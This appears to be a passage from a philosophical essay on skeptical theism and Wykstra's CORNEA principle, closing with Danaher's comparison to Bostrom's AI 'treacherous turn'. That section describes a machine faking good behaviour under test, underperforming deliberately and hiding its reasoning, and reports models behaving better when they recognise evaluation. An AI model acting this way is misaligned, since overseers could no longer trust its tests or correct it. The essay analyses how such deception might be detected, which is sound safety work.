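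1/91 − 1/92 = 1/(91 × 92)

The chance of no nap today, before any record, was 1/2. Dividing by this gives the probability of the 90-day record if the boy is awake today:

2/(91 × 92), or about .0002

This is far below .5 because a child who misses a nap today is more likely to be one who often misses naps, and such a child would hardly ever go 90 days without missing one. The father's evidence therefore meets the condition.

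The example also shows why meeting the condition is not enough. Even if the boy is asleep today, a perfect record has a probability of only about .022. But it is 91 times as probable if he is asleep as if he is awake, and that ratio raises his father's credence that he is asleep from .5 to .989. This is just short of levering evidence, and the father would need 98 days to reach .99.

McBrayer's other main example is a lottery. A ticket-holder who doesn't know how many tickets there are learns that his odds are one in a million, and comes to believe that he will lose. He would have learned the same thing even if he had been about to win. Wykstra and Perrine first repair the example. If every size of lottery from one ticket to a million is equally likely, the holder's chance of winning is already only about 1 in 70,000, so he should have expected to lose from the start.

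In their version, a man called Holt owns the only ticket in a church raffle and one of a million tickets in another raffle. His brother steals one of the two, and Holt cannot tell which. The brother, who always confesses truthfully, then says he took the church ticket. Holt had thought he was about as likely to hold a winner as a loser, and he is now almost certain that he holds a loser. If the ticket he has left happened to be a winner, his brother would still have made the same confession, as McBrayer says. But if we know only that Holt holds a winner, the odds are about a million to one that he still has the church ticket and that his brother confessed to taking the other. The probability that his brother confessed to taking the church ticket is then about one in a million, so this evidence meets the condition too.

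Wykstra and Perrine think people who follow McBrayer's reading are tempted to use the evidence before they have weighed it. To decide which winning situation is most like the actual one, we assume that Holt has the ticket from the big lottery, which we know only from the confession.

### An urn and some mammoths

Perrine noticed a gap in this reply. If a low probability always implied the corresponding statement about the most similar situation, McBrayer's objection would return. Perrine uses an urn with a crimson, a scarlet, a cream and a blue ball to show that it doesn't. If you did not draw the crimson ball, the probability that you drew a red one is only 1/3. But it is false that you would not have drawn a red ball if you had not drawn the crimson one, since you might have drawn the scarlet one.

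Merlussi and Miranda object that this relies on the philosopher David Lewis's theory of such statements, which allows several situations to tie for most similar. Robert Stalnaker's rival theory allows no ties. Under his theory, the statement about the urn is neither true nor false, but Perrine needed it to be false. Merlussi and Miranda add that many theists rely on logical principles that fit Stalnaker's theory better.

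The nap seems a better example than the urn. The 90-day record is very improbable if the boy is awake today, but we would naturally say that the record would have been the same if a spicy lunch had kept him awake. The nap example also does not depend on a tie between situations. Merlussi and Miranda dispute it by comparing it with a case about mammoths. They say the most similar situation in which mammoths are not extinct is one where we have noticed them, not one where a few have hidden from us all this time. Likewise, they argue, if the father's evidence is really strong, the most similar situation in which his son is awake has a different past.

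This is hard to accept, because a surviving population of mammoths needs a past in which they kept breeding and people could have seen them, whereas one missed nap needs only an unusual lunch. Merlussi and Miranda concede that changing the past does not work for the lottery, and suggest amending CORNEA so that the person's situation need only be different at the time or shortly afterwards. The probabilistic version looks like the better way to defend CORNEA, since it handles both of McBrayer's examples without a theory of similar situations.

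### Does CORNEA start a regress?

Swinburne criticised CORNEA in 1988, and Wykstra and Perrine note that his critique also assumes that CORNEA is akin to Nozick's condition. Anyone who starts from Swinburne's principle of credulity may also suspect that CORNEA leads to a regress. Under CORNEA, you may say that there appears to be no elephant in the room only if you can reasonably believe that you would have seen one. That belief rests on your eyesight appearing to be good. But you may rely on that appearance only if you can reasonably believe that you would have noticed bad eyesight, and so on.

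Perrine doesn't require you to work through all these beliefs before saying anything about the room. That requirement would make CORNEA unusable. He assumes only that someone justified in believing one probability is also justified in believing the others that follow from it, or would be, for example after thinking it through. He also applies his principle only to claims that something is levering evidence. Your belief that people with normal sight seldom overlook elephants is not a claim of that kind, and a lifetime of looking into rooms can support it. CORE does not start the regress, because it does not require anyone to believe anything.

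The regress does show that people must at some point trust their faculties without independent proof that they work. But this does not entitle the doctor to trust his eyes to detect a virus, because he has good reason to think they would miss one.

### The dog behind the boiler

Andrew Graham and Stephen Maitzen raised a more technical objection, that CORNEA violates closure in ways nobody should tolerate. Closure is the principle that if you know one thing, and know that another follows from it, you are in a position to know the other.

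The garage from earlier illustrates the problem. You look in and see no dog. You can say that there appears to be none, because you would probably have seen one. If there is no dog in the garage, there is no dog hidden behind the boiler. But you would not have seen one there, so CORNEA does not let you say that there appears to be no dog behind the boiler. It seems strange that you can make the larger claim but not the smaller one that follows from it.

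Wykstra (2007), in *Cornea, Carnap, and Current Closure Befuddlement*, answers that closure holds for static support and that CORNEA is about dynamic support. Suppose half of 1,000 garages have a dog, and the 1% of dogs that you miss are the ones behind the boiler. You will see no dog in 505 garages, of which 500 have none and 5 have one behind the boiler. Seeing no dog therefore raises the probability that there is no dog from .5 to .990, but lowers the probability that there is no dog behind the boiler from .995 to .990.

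So you should be just as sure that there is no hidden dog as that there is no dog, which is all that closure requires here. But your confidence that there is no hidden dog doesn't come from looking, since looking slightly reduced it. Similarly, the glimpse of a red card doubles the chance that the card is the jack of hearts but leaves the chance that it is a jack at 1 in 13. Wykstra's answer seems right, because anyone who measures evidence by how much it changes a probability will get these results, whether or not they accept CORNEA.

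### When a harm simply seems pointless

Some philosophers think that Rowe never needed an inference. A person who witnesses a child's agony may not search for reasons, because it just seems to her that nothing could justify it. According to Michael Huemer's "phenomenal conservatism", if something seems true to a person, she is justified in believing it unless she has reason to doubt it. Trent Dougherty has used similar principles to argue that a strong enough impression of this kind can justify believing that there is gratuitous evil. Plantinga calls an argument of this sort "the best version of the atheological case from evil", though he does not accept its conclusion.

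Tweedt argues that CORNEA applies even when someone forms a belief without inference, because the experience must still support the belief based on it. When you see water falling from the sky and believe that it is raining, you may not infer anything, but your experience justifies the belief only because it is a good indication of rain. We can therefore ask whether we would probably have had the same experience if the belief were false. According to skeptical theists, we would be horrified by a child's agony whether or not God had a reason for permitting it, so the horror is not levering evidence that he had none.

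Dougherty can retreat to the claim that the experience gives us at least *some* reason. Tweedt answers that a weak reason is not enough for an argument that there is *probably* gratuitous evil. He also proposes a stronger condition: evidence supports a hypothesis at all only if the evidence is more likely to be different if the hypothesis is false than if it is true. He thinks the experience of a terrible evil fails this condition too, because our ignorance of God's reasons makes us just as likely to have the experience whether or not the evil is gratuitous.

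This last step goes too far. If we have no idea what God's reasons are like, we cannot say whether the two probabilities are equal. We may lack grounds for calling the experience evidence, but Tweedt has not shown that it is worthless.

Perrine instead accepts that CORNEA-1 and phenomenal conservatism conflict. If it seems to someone that she has levering evidence, but she has no justification for thinking that the evidence would be improbable if she were wrong, she is justified according to phenomenal conservatism but not according to CORNEA-1. Perrine would give up phenomenal conservatism, because tea leaves may make it seem to a woman that she will be promoted, but we would not ordinarily call her belief justified.

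Phenomenal conservatives can reply that she has, or ought to have, other beliefs that count against trusting tea leaves. Perrine thinks this reply correctly finds her belief unjustified but misses the reason, which is where the belief came from. They can also insist that she is justified, perhaps meaning only that she is blameless. Perrine objects that we don't normally use "justified" that way. When we learn that someone is justified in disagreeing with us, we take it as a reason to reconsider our view, and it would be odd to reconsider merely because that person is blameless.

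This dispute about justification is unresolved, but it matters less here than one might expect. The doctor knows that viruses are invisible, and even a phenomenal conservative can accept that this gives him a reason to distrust his impression that the needle is clean. The two sides will disagree mainly about people who have never asked whether they would notice a reason if there were one. A bereaved mother in the town may be one of them, and phenomenal conservatives would say that she is justified in thinking her child's death pointless. Members of the inquiry are paid to ask whether they would notice a reason, so they could not rely on the impression that the death was pointless alone.

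### Failing the test is not evidence of a reason

A noseeum argument that fails the test gives no grounds for saying that there is no reason, but its failure isn't evidence that there is one. Likewise, the fact that viruses are invisible doesn't show that the needle is contaminated. You refuse the needle because you know how dirty floors are and what an infection could do to you. If the doctor had dropped it into a sterile tray, his inspection would have been just as worthless, but the needle would probably have been clean.

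If an observer would see no reason whether or not there was one, failing to see one should not change her confidence that there is one. But evidence can fail Wykstra's test and still carry some weight. Someone who starts undecided and would miss nine reasons out of ten should be .526 sure that there is none after failing to see one. Perrine objects to defining skeptical theism as the view that seemingly unjustified evils make no difference to the probability that God exists. He says that even if they make some difference, they might never be enough to make atheism reasonable.

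The same limits apply to anyone who defends the machine. Suppose the inquiry decides that it would probably have missed the machine's reason for letting the infection spread. Defenders could then reject a newspaper's claim that the inquiry had found strong evidence that the deaths were pointless. But they could not conclude that the machine had a good reason, because the inquiry's failure to find one does not support that. They would need other evidence, such as a record of earlier decisions that turned out well. The machine's critics may have other evidence too. If the machine had ignored warnings from a dozen other poor towns and acted on every warning from a rich one, this could be strong evidence against it, provided that such a pattern would be unlikely if it had good reasons.

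## The probabilists: an unseen reason is weak evidence that may add up

An observer who would miss nine reasons out of ten fails Wykstra's test, but seeing no reason should still make her slightly more confident that there is none. Philosophers who approach the problem through probability focus on that small change. In *Evil and Evidence*, Benton, Hawthorne and Isaacs (2016) think that notions such as CORNEA and levering evidence have caused confusion, which they try to clear up with a probabilistic theory of evidence. On such a theory, anything that raises the probability of a claim is evidence for it, so it is usually more useful to ask how strong the evidence is than whether there is any.

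### Some evidence, but how much?

Suppose an inquiry would find only one in 21 justifying reasons and would yield no false positives. The garage calculation then gives a likelihood ratio of 1.05, so finding nothing raises the probability that there is no reason from .500 to .512.

When the inquiry found no reason, the probability that there is none had to rise. Before the inquiry reports, your confidence that there is a reason should equal the average of your confidence if it finds one and your confidence if it doesn't, weighted by how likely each result is. So if finding a reason would make you more confident, not finding one must make you less confident. You learn nothing only if the inquiry is equally likely to report a reason whether or not there is one, as when a doctor looks for viruses with his naked eye.

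Benton and colleagues apply the same rule to evil in general. A world of pleasures without pain would be evidence for God, so they conclude that a world with evil is evidence against him. But the two pieces of evidence need not be equally strong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a painless world is .1 if God exists and .001 if he does not. If the probability of God starts at .5, a painless world would raise it to .990, but a world with some evil would lower it only to .474.

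Callahan (2016), in *On the Problem of Paradise*, accepts that the argument is valid but gives some reasons to doubt that a painless world would be evidence for God. She also points out that the argument is about learning only that there is some evil, as one might from an oracle. People who look at the world learn much more, and we would have to assess the weight of what they learn separately. The thesis of *What to Expect* is compatible with the total amounts and kinds of evil being evidence against God, even if most single evil events are not.

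### Levering evidence and the doctor's die

Benton and colleagues object that Wykstra and Perrine's definition of levering evidence has strange results. The definition requires evidence to move a person's credence from .5 or lower to .99 or higher. Evidence that takes someone from .6 to .99 therefore doesn't count as levering, and neither does evidence that takes someone from .1 to .9, because .9 falls short of belief.

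Perrine replies that "levering evidence" is an explication, a term whose stipulated definition replaces a looser one for some purpose. One ecologist may define a plant's health by its mass above ground and another by its resistance to disease, and neither is mistaken. He adds that his critics' notion of evidence also has odd results. If anything that raises a claim's probability is evidence for it, learning that Michael Phelps went swimming yesterday is evidence that he drowned yesterday.

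This is a fair defence of the definition, but the likelihood ratios show its limits. Moving someone from .1 to .9 takes a ratio of 81, and moving someone from .5 to .99 takes a ratio of 99. Evidence with a ratio of 81 would move an undecided person to .988, and it is hard to see why falling so slightly short of .99 should matter. Perrine's term is useful for asking whether Rowe's argument could turn an agnostic into an atheist, as Rowe thought it could. But Benton and colleagues are right that the ratio is better for comparing strengths of evidence.

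Their objection to CORNEA uses the doctor again. He looks at the needle, sees no viruses, and then rolls a die, which comes up 3. His evidence is now that he saw no viruses *and* rolled a 3. If the needle is contaminated, the probability of this evidence is only 1/6. CORNEA-1 requires this probability to be below .5, so the doctor passes a test he failed before rolling the die.

Perrine answers that CORNEA-1 is only a necessary condition, and that he never meant it to rule out every bad inference. He is right, so the die does not show that the principle is false. He also says that the doctor's new argument has a different form from Rowe's, because it starts from the needle and the die together and ends with the needle alone. This is less convincing, since CORNEA-1 is supposed to apply to any claim to have levering evidence. His best reply, in a footnote, is that the doctor is equally likely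 to see nothing and roll a 3 whether or not the needle is clean, so the evidence favours neither possibility.

But Perrine compares two probabilities in this reply, and CORNEA-1 uses only one. Replacing .5 with the stricter limit of .0101 would not help. If the doctor rolled three dice, the probability of his exact evidence would be 1/216, or about .0046, and he would still know nothing about the needle. Any sufficiently detailed evidence, such as the exact contents of a long official report on an outbreak, is improbable whatever the truth is. CORNEA is a good quick check when the evidence is simply "we saw nothing", which is nearly certain if there is nothing to see. For more detailed evidence, we need the ratio of the two probabilities.

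### Draper compares predictions

The philosopher Paul Draper has developed an argument from evil that does not depend on our failure to see God's reasons. In *Where skeptical theism fails, skeptical atheism prevails*, he explains that such an argument must show that a known fact about evil is more probable if God does not exist than if he does. The fact is strong evidence only if it is many times more probable.

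Perrine and Wykstra, in *Skeptical Theism, Abductive Atheology, and Theory Versioning*, set out Draper's argument before replying to it. Draper takes as his evidence the whole mixture of good and bad in the world, including how pain and pleasure, or triumph and tragedy, are distributed, and compares how well theism and naturalism predict it. A naturalist, in Draper's sense, thinks minds depend on the physical world and not the other way round. A naturalist therefore accepts a "hypothesis of indifference", that no mind behind the universe is trying to promote good or prevent harm.

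Draper imagines two long-lived aliens, Natty the naturalist and Theo the theist, who watch life evolve on Earth. They have seen that only a small proportion of plants flourish. When the first animals that can feel pain appear, Natty expects them to fare about as badly. Theo is less sure, because God might care more about creatures that can suffer. The animals do fare as badly, so Natty predicted better, and Draper thinks the same thing happens at every later stage. Draper only needs to show that Theo has a reason to hesitate over forecasts that turn out to be correct, not that theism predicts a happy world.

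Suppose that at each of five stages, Natty gives what happens a probability of .9 and Theo gives it .6. Each stage favours naturalism by 1.5 to 1, and the five together favour it by about 7.6 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely would now give theism a probability of only .116. Draper also argues that naturalism is the simpler hypothesis and that theism has no other advantage large enough to make up the difference.

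A mixture of good and bad may also count against a perfectly malicious creator. *Skeptical Demonism* compares specific versions of perfect goodness, perfect malice and indifference. It argues that if the mixture makes it unreasonable to believe in perfect malice, theists have to explain why the mixture doesn't also make it unreasonable to believe in perfect goodness.

Perrine and Wykstra concede that what was enough to answer Rowe "may not suffice" against Draper. Wykstra objected to inferring that there is no reason from the fact that we see none, and Draper doesn't make that inference. CORNEA-1 doesn't block his argument either, because a detailed record of the world's goods and harms, like the doctor's three dice, is improbable on any hypothesis. Emphasising how little we understand of God's purposes may even weaken the believer's position, because it leaves the believer with less idea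 than Natty of what to expect.

A skeptical theist might say that God could have unknown reasons for permitting the suffering we see. Draper replies that, before we look, God is just as likely to have unknown reasons for preventing it. If he is right, the mere possibility of unknown reasons does not help Theo predict the mixture.

### Versions of a theory

Most believers hold a more specific view than theism. Draper reads the philosopher Richard Otte as arguing that Draper's evidence is therefore irrelevant to, for example, a Christian whose beliefs already include the suffering we find. Perrine and Wykstra agree with Draper that this reply fails, because a specific version of theism cannot be more probable than theism itself.

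Their example is a student who sees Wykstra at a midweek Mass and decides he is Roman Catholic. The student then learns that he teaches at Calvin College and takes communion every Sunday at a Christian Reformed church. To save the theory, the student could add that Wykstra is on a secret mission from the Vatican to divide the Reformed church. The new theory fits the evidence perfectly, but it was extremely improbable to begin with.

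An extra claim can help a theory if there is independent reason to think the claim is true given the theory. Perrine and Wykstra imagine two physicists in about 1880. Smooth thinks matter is continuous, and Grain thinks it consists of tiny grains that nobody can cut through. Each time technology allows a finer cut, they can still cut wherever they like, which Smooth had confidently predicted and Grain had not. Then an experiment with olive oil on a pond shows the oil can spread into a layer about a billionth of a metre thick, so if there are grains, they are far too small for any available tool to reach. Grain can now predict the successful cuts as confidently as Smooth.

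Draper allows that a doctrine such as life after death could in principle rescue theism in a similar way. The doctrine would have to be very probable if God exists and make the observed mixture much more probable than indifference does. Perrine and Wykstra point out that making the mixture "about as probable" as indifference does would be enough. They suggest that Theo might first think God's reasons are easy to see, fail in her first forecast, and move to a more modest view. On this view, we know some of what God values but often cannot see how it connects with particular harms, and he may value regular laws of nature and continuity between forms of life. Theo would then expect much the same as Natty in later rounds.

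They also say it is up to Draper to show that no good version of theism can do this. In their view, he hasn't yet collected the evidence he would need, such as how many ants die young compared with fawns.

The evidence that changes Theo's mind can also favor indifference over theism, however. In Perrine and Wykstra's illustration, the naive view starts at .48, and the modest view rises from .001 to .48. If these figures are shares of theism's probability and the shift came entirely from observing the mixture, then the modest view made the mixture 480 times as probable as theism as a whole did, because its share grew by a factor of 480. If indifference predicted the mixture as well as the modest view did, then it also made the mixture 480 times as probable as theism did.

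Perrine and Wykstra offer these figures only as a visual aid, so they are not committed to that result. But the general point holds. When failed predictions shift most of a theory's probability to a version that used to be unlikely, the theory as a whole has already become much less probable. It need not lose much more, because the remaining version predicts as well as its rival. Theo avoids the initial loss only if she has independent grounds for the modest view, like the oil on the pond.

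### If nobody can say what God would permit

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen would reject Draper's comparison at an earlier step, because he holds that we cannot give any probability to the world's pattern of suffering assuming that God exists. Climenhaga (2025), in *If We Can’t Tell What Theism Predicts*, argues that anyone who takes this position can't tell whether God exists either.

Suppose a believer's other evidence makes her .99 sure that God exists, and the pattern of suffering has a probability of .5 if God does not exist. If the pattern has a probability of 1 given that God exists, she should end up .995 sure of God. If that probability is .0001, she should end up only .019 sure. A believer who cannot choose between these two figures should not be confident, however good her other evidence is.

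Simek (2025), in *The Limits of Skeptical Theism*, extends this to single evils. The probability of a collection of evils, given God, is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. He argues that we can't know anything about this product if we know nothing about the individual probabilities. He considers the objection that scientists can predict how a cloud of particles will behave without being able to predict any single particle. He replies that they have separate information about the whole cloud, and that a skeptical theist would need similar information about why God might permit so much evil.

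This is a good argument against the claim that we are completely ignorant of God's reasons. It has less force against the modest view Perrine and Wykstra prefer, that we are unsure of those reasons but can still make rough estimates. Simek thinks few skeptical theists are this moderate.

### A hundred unexplained permissions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an argument from evil can start from one harm or from many. Perrine says that CORNEA applies in the same way if Rowe adds more cases, since this only gives him a larger body of evidence. But many pieces of weak evidence can together be strong evidence.

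None of these philosophers discusses machines, and the figures that follow are invented. Suppose the machine in the outbreak case goes on to permit 100 harms, all of them unexplained. We want to compare two hypotheses, that it is a good agent, which permits harms only for justifying reasons, and that it is a rival, which never has such a reason. If each inquiry would find one reason in 21, each unexplained permission has a likelihood ratio of 1.05 in favour of the rival. If the cases are also independent, so that the result of one search doesn't affect the probability of the next given either hypothesis, we can multiply the ratios:

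1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131

| Unexplained permissions | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the rival, starting from .5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | .512 |
| 10 | 1.63 | .620 |
| 50 | 11.5 | .920 |
| 100 | 131 | .992 |

So observers who miss more than 95% of the reasons could still end up almost certain that the machine had none. Someone who misses a flea 99% of the time could become .99 sure that a garage has no flea by looking 458 times, if the looks were independent. But they aren't independent if you always look from the door and the flea lives behind the boiler, and then you could learn nothing from even a thousand looks.

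Independence also matters if we ask whether *any* of the harms was gratuitous. Simek reports an argument by Luis Oliveira that a large enough collection of probably pointless evils is sufficient evidence that at least one is pointless. The individual probabilities need not be high. If each of 100 harms independently has a .05 chance of being gratuitous, the probability that at least one is gratuitous is .994.

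Joshua Seachris and Linda Zagzebski, whom Simek also cites, suggest that a reason that justifies God in permitting one evil might also justify permitting similar ones. If a single policy justified either all 100 of the machine's permissions or none of them, the probability that any was gratuitous would still be only .05. Leaving decisions about infections to local health officers might be such a policy.

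### An agent with a settled policy

When one agent is responsible for all 100 permissions, its policy on giving explanations can link the cases too. Suppose a good agent is equally likely to be open, explaining 80% of the harms it permits, or secretive, explaining none. The rival explains none either, and for now suppose that nobody can discover a reason without being told.

In a hypothetical population of 100 rivals and 100 good agents, 50 of the good agents are open and 50 are secretive. Each of the 200 permits one harm. All the rivals leave it unexplained, as do the 50 secretive agents and 10 of the open ones, so the likelihood ratio in favor of a rival is 100/60, or about 1.67. After a second harm, only 2 of the open agents have explained nothing, and the ratio is 100/52, or about 1.92. After a third, it is about 1.98. The secretive agents never explain anything, so the ratio cannot exceed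 2, and an observer who starts out undecided cannot become more than .667 sure that she is dealing with a rival. If we wrongly treated the harms as independent, the ratio would reach about 165 after ten.

The limit depends on how likely a good agent was to be secretive in the first place:

| Chance that a good agent is secretive | Highest possible ratio | Highest probability of the rival, starting from .5 |
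|---|---|---|
| .9 | 1.11 | .526 |
| .5 | 2 | .667 |
| .1 | 10 | .909 |
| .01 | 100 | .990 |

The machine's defenders therefore can't dismiss a long run of unexplained harms just by saying that a good agent might keep its reasons to itself. They need grounds for thinking it quite probably would, because otherwise their explanation is too much like the one about the secret agent from the Vatican.

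This second model fits a single machine with a settled policy better than simple multiplication. Once open agents are almost ruled out, another unexplained harm is just as likely from a secretive good agent as from the rival. Multiplying would be more appropriate for 100 machines whose aims and policies were not systematically similar, but then we would be testing a claim about all of them rather than about one machine's character.

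A long run from one machine can still be informative if investigators would sometimes discover a reason that it hasn't given them. Suppose they would find one in 21 of a secretive good agent's reasons, with an independent chance in each case. If they find none, the first few cases nearly rule out the open agents, which doubles the odds in favour of the rival, and every case also multiplies those odds by 1.05. After 100 cases the odds would have grown by a factor of about 263. The chances would not be independent if, for example, the machine stored all its reasons in one archive that the investigators could not open.

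The investigators can also follow Draper and compare the harms the machine permits with those it prevents. Secrecy doesn't explain why an infection spreads in one town and not in another. If the machine let infections spread mainly in weeks when its medical teams were busy saving more people elsewhere, that would favour the hypothesis that it is good. If it let them spread just as often when the teams had nothing to do, each new case could count against that hypothesis, even if the machine never explained anything.

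## Danaher: a wide cognitive gap also hides bad aims

Investigators who compare the harms a machine permits with the harms it prevents assume that its conduct reveals its aims. But a machine that wanted their trust, and knew what they were checking, could behave in whatever way would win it. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher (2015) argues that people who fear superintelligence reason much like people who defend God against arguments from evil. Both hold that we cannot infer the purposes of a far greater mind from the little we see it do. Despite the word "doomsayers" in his title, Danaher sympathises with people who fear superintelligence, and says he wants to "debug" their argument.

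### The treacherous turn

Danaher takes the argument for doom from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It has three premises. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Its intelligence would not guarantee good aims, because almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Whatever its final goal, it would probably want more resources, which could include those that people need to live. Bostrom concludes that humanity could easily become extinct. Danaher has doubts about the premises but sets them aside.

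An obvious reply is to test the machine before releasing it. Its builders could keep it in a "box", a closed environment that simulates the real world, and let it out only after it had behaved well in many trials.

Bostrom answers with what he calls the "treacherous turn". A clever enough machine with bad aims would realise that its builders will release it only if it behaves well, so it would behave well until nobody could stop it, and then pursue its real aims. Danaher compares this to pretending to be uninterested in a colleague's research so that they will talk about it freely, and then publishing their ideas first.

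The machine could also hide its abilities by deliberately failing the harder tests. Bostrom imagines one that gets its builders to destroy it because it predicts they will build a successor with similar goals. Inspecting its code and internal workings might not help, since it could expect the inspection and disguise its thinking. There may be a brief moment when the machine has thought of deceiving people but has not yet hidden the evidence, though Bostrom thinks it could quickly hide that as well.

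### From "seems benign" to "is benign"

Rowe reasoned that suffering which seems pointless probably is pointless. Builders who test their machine make the same kind of inference when they conclude that it is probably benign because it seems benign. Skeptical theists reject Rowe's inference because of the gap between human minds and God's, and Bostrom rejects the builders' inference because of a similar gap between human minds and the machine's.

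Danaher finds only three real differences between the cases:

- God has the greatest possible intelligence and power, whereas a superintelligence would merely have far more of both than people do.
- God is usually supposed to have created the universe, so everything in it is some evidence of his character. Most of what we see would tell us nothing about a machine's.
- Skeptical theists stop us from inferring evil from apparent evil, whereas Bostrom stops us from inferring goodness from apparent goodness.

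He thinks the underlying similarity survives all three.

A more important difference is that Bostrom's argument needs an agent with a motive to look good, whereas Wykstra's needs only an ignorant observer. God need not be hiding anything, just as a parent need not hide her reasons from a one-month-old baby who could not understand them. Danaher describes the agent's motive in detail but does not count it as a difference between the arguments.

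A machine's aims are harder to detect if it has a motive to hide them. A better test for fleas will find more fleas, because fleas don't change their behaviour to beat the test, but a machine that wants to pass may change its own. It might not need to be much cleverer than its examiners, since confidence tricksters regularly deceive people as intelligent as themselves. So a machine could hide its aims even when the cognitive gap is narrow enough for people to understand any reasons it gave.

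But a motive also gives observers something to look for. A machine that behaves well only to win trust should behave worse when it believes that nobody is watching or that nobody can stop it. An observer's ignorance alone gives no reason to expect this pattern. Testers who could make the machine believe it was unobserved would therefore learn something about its aims. Bostrom would answer that a superintelligence might see through the trick, and the width of the cognitive gap does matter here, because a wider gap would make the trick easier for the machine to detect.

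### Absurd, or a reason for far more caution?

Danaher borrows his next step from critics of skeptical theism. Suppose a walker in the woods finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. She should obviously help. But the critics say that if she thinks God may have an unknown reason for permitting the child's suffering, she should worry that a rescue would prevent some greater good. They conclude that she should give up skeptical theism because it leads to moral paralysis. Danaher doesn't say whether they are right, but he asks whether belief in the treacherous turn has similar drawbacks.

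Danaher thinks a wide cognitive gap can also hide bad aims, though only in our dealings with AI. If a machine could hide its intelligence, one might already have done so. His examples in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program. For all anyone could tell, they might have been hiding their intelligence and waiting to act.

This leads Danaher to two opposite conclusions. One is that Bostrom's idea is absurd and that Bostrom should abandon or revise it. Engineers constantly predict how a system will behave from how it has behaved, and they are usually right. Danaher also thinks the treacherous turn restates an old doubt raised by the philosopher David Hume, who argued that we cannot infer that the sun will rise tomorrow from the fact that it has risen every day so far. People rightly ignore this doubt in everyday life. On this view, AI could still be dangerous,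 but cautious testing would be a sensible response.

The other conclusion is that Bostrom is right and should be far more worried than he is. We know only a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of what is possible, so we can't dismiss a scenario because it seems outlandish. If so, Danaher says, we should shut down all existing AI research and hope that no machine has already made the turn. He adds that doubt may be more reasonable about a machine than about God, because all of creation is evidence about God, while laboratory observers see only how the machine behaves in an artificial setting.

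Danaher doesn't choose between these conclusions. He says people in the debate need to settle what standard a claim about a superintelligence must meet before they take it seriously.

Both conclusions depend on reading Bostrom as saying that good behaviour is worthless as evidence. Danaher has some grounds for this reading, since Bostrom uses the treacherous turn against several different safety proposals, but he admits that some amount of evidence might satisfy Bostrom. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that good behaviour is only slight evidence of good aims. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of machines with good aims would pass a test and so would 80% of machines with bad aims. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.19 in favour of good aims, which raises a prior probability of .5 to .543. Someone who accepts these figures should keep testing but should not release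 a machine on the basis of this test alone.

Even if good behaviour were worthless as evidence, we would have no reason to suspect Watson. Suppose that, given what engineers know about how they built it, the chance that it is a hidden superintelligence is one in a billion. If it would behave the same way whether or not it was one, its behaviour doesn't change that chance.

The case for shutting down research needs a substantial prior too. Danaher suggests that a risk of .05 or .1 might be enough to act on when human survival is at stake. But the cognitive gap can't show that the risk is that high, so people would have to estimate it from other evidence, such as how developers train their machines and how often training produces aims that nobody intended.

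The comparison with Hume is also weaker than it looks. Hume's doubt applies to every regularity and gives no special reason to expect any of them to end, but Bostrom argues that the machine would lose its incentive to behave well once nobody could stop it. An employer may similarly wonder whether a new recruit will stay as punctual after his probation ends, without doubting induction in general.

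### Models that recognise a test

Evidence since 2015 has weakened the charge of absurdity. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported that advanced models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and tend to misbehave less when they recognise it. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a model that behaves well in a test will behave equally well in use.

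This is only one part of the treacherous turn. A model may have learned during training that good conduct is rewarded in situations that look like tests, without planning what to do later. The researchers could also detect when models recognized a test, partly because this often appears in the reasoning that models write before answering. So the evidence makes Bostrom's basic worry more plausible, but it doesn't support his picture of a machine that hides its thoughts from every inspection.

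It doesn't refute that picture either. If a model did conceal its aims perfectly, researchers would have nothing to report. Arguing that no such model exists because nobody has caught one is a noseeum inference. It fails Wykstra's condition, CORNEA, because nobody would expect to catch such a model even if it existed.

### The machine's good works

Danaher does not discuss a machine that lets people die without explanation, so applying his argument to the outbreak case goes beyond his paper. The machine's defenders might say its mind is so far above ours that the inquiry would almost certainly have missed its reason for letting the infection spread. They might then point out that it has ended two epidemics and halved infant deaths, and conclude that it plainly cares about people.

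If the cognitive gap between us and a superintelligence is wide enough to hide a good behind an apparent harm, it may also be wide enough to hide a harm behind an apparent benefit. Danaher makes a similar point against people who say that the benefits of superintelligence justify the risks. We can tell whether a benefit seems good to us now, but we can't tell whether it is good overall if we can't follow its long-term effects. Even when a benefit is real, a machine with bad aims may have provided it to win trust.

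Good works might prove little about a machine's aims. In a hypothetical group of 200 machines, 100 have good aims and 100 have bad aims. Of those with bad aims, 60 are patient and never give themselves away, while 40 are careless and each have a 30% chance per year of doing something that exposes them. After ten years, only about one careless machine is still undetected, so the machines with spotless records are the 100 good ones and about 61 bad ones. The probability that a machine with a spotless record has good aims is then .621. A longer record cannot raise this probability above 100/160, or .625.

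The same reasoning applied to secretive good agents, with the roles reversed. If greater intelligence made 90 of the 100 bad machines patient, the highest possible probability of good aims would fall to .526. Defenders who stress the machine's intelligence may therefore weaken their own evidence that its aims are good.

Critics of the machine face a similar restriction. If they dismiss the end of the epidemics as evidence of good aims because nobody can understand such a mind, they cannot treat the outbreak as proof that the machine is bad. The outbreak may still be stronger evidence than the end of the epidemics, because a machine that wants trust has a motive to produce apparent benefits and usually has none to produce apparent harms.

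The defenders might do better with a record of earlier harms for which investigators eventually found a justifying reason every time. That was the sort of evidence the families needed for a Moore shift. But it also shows that people can find the machine's reasons, which makes it harder to excuse the failure to find one now. Suppose investigators found the reason in all 20 earlier cases. If every rate of success seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that they would miss a reason in the next case is 1/22. Suppose also that the record makes the families 99 to 1 confident that the machine had a reason this time. When a comparable search finds nothing, their odds should fall to 4.5 to 1, or a probability of .818. They can still trust the machine, but much less firmly. (If the earlier reasons took years to emerge, and the inquiry has had only months, the fall should be smaller.)

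Defenders who want to keep the gap very wide need evidence of good aims that does not depend on the machine's conduct. They could look at how its builders trained it or at its internal workings. Bostrom doubts that inspection would work against a clever enough machine, but that depends partly on the tools, which people might improve.

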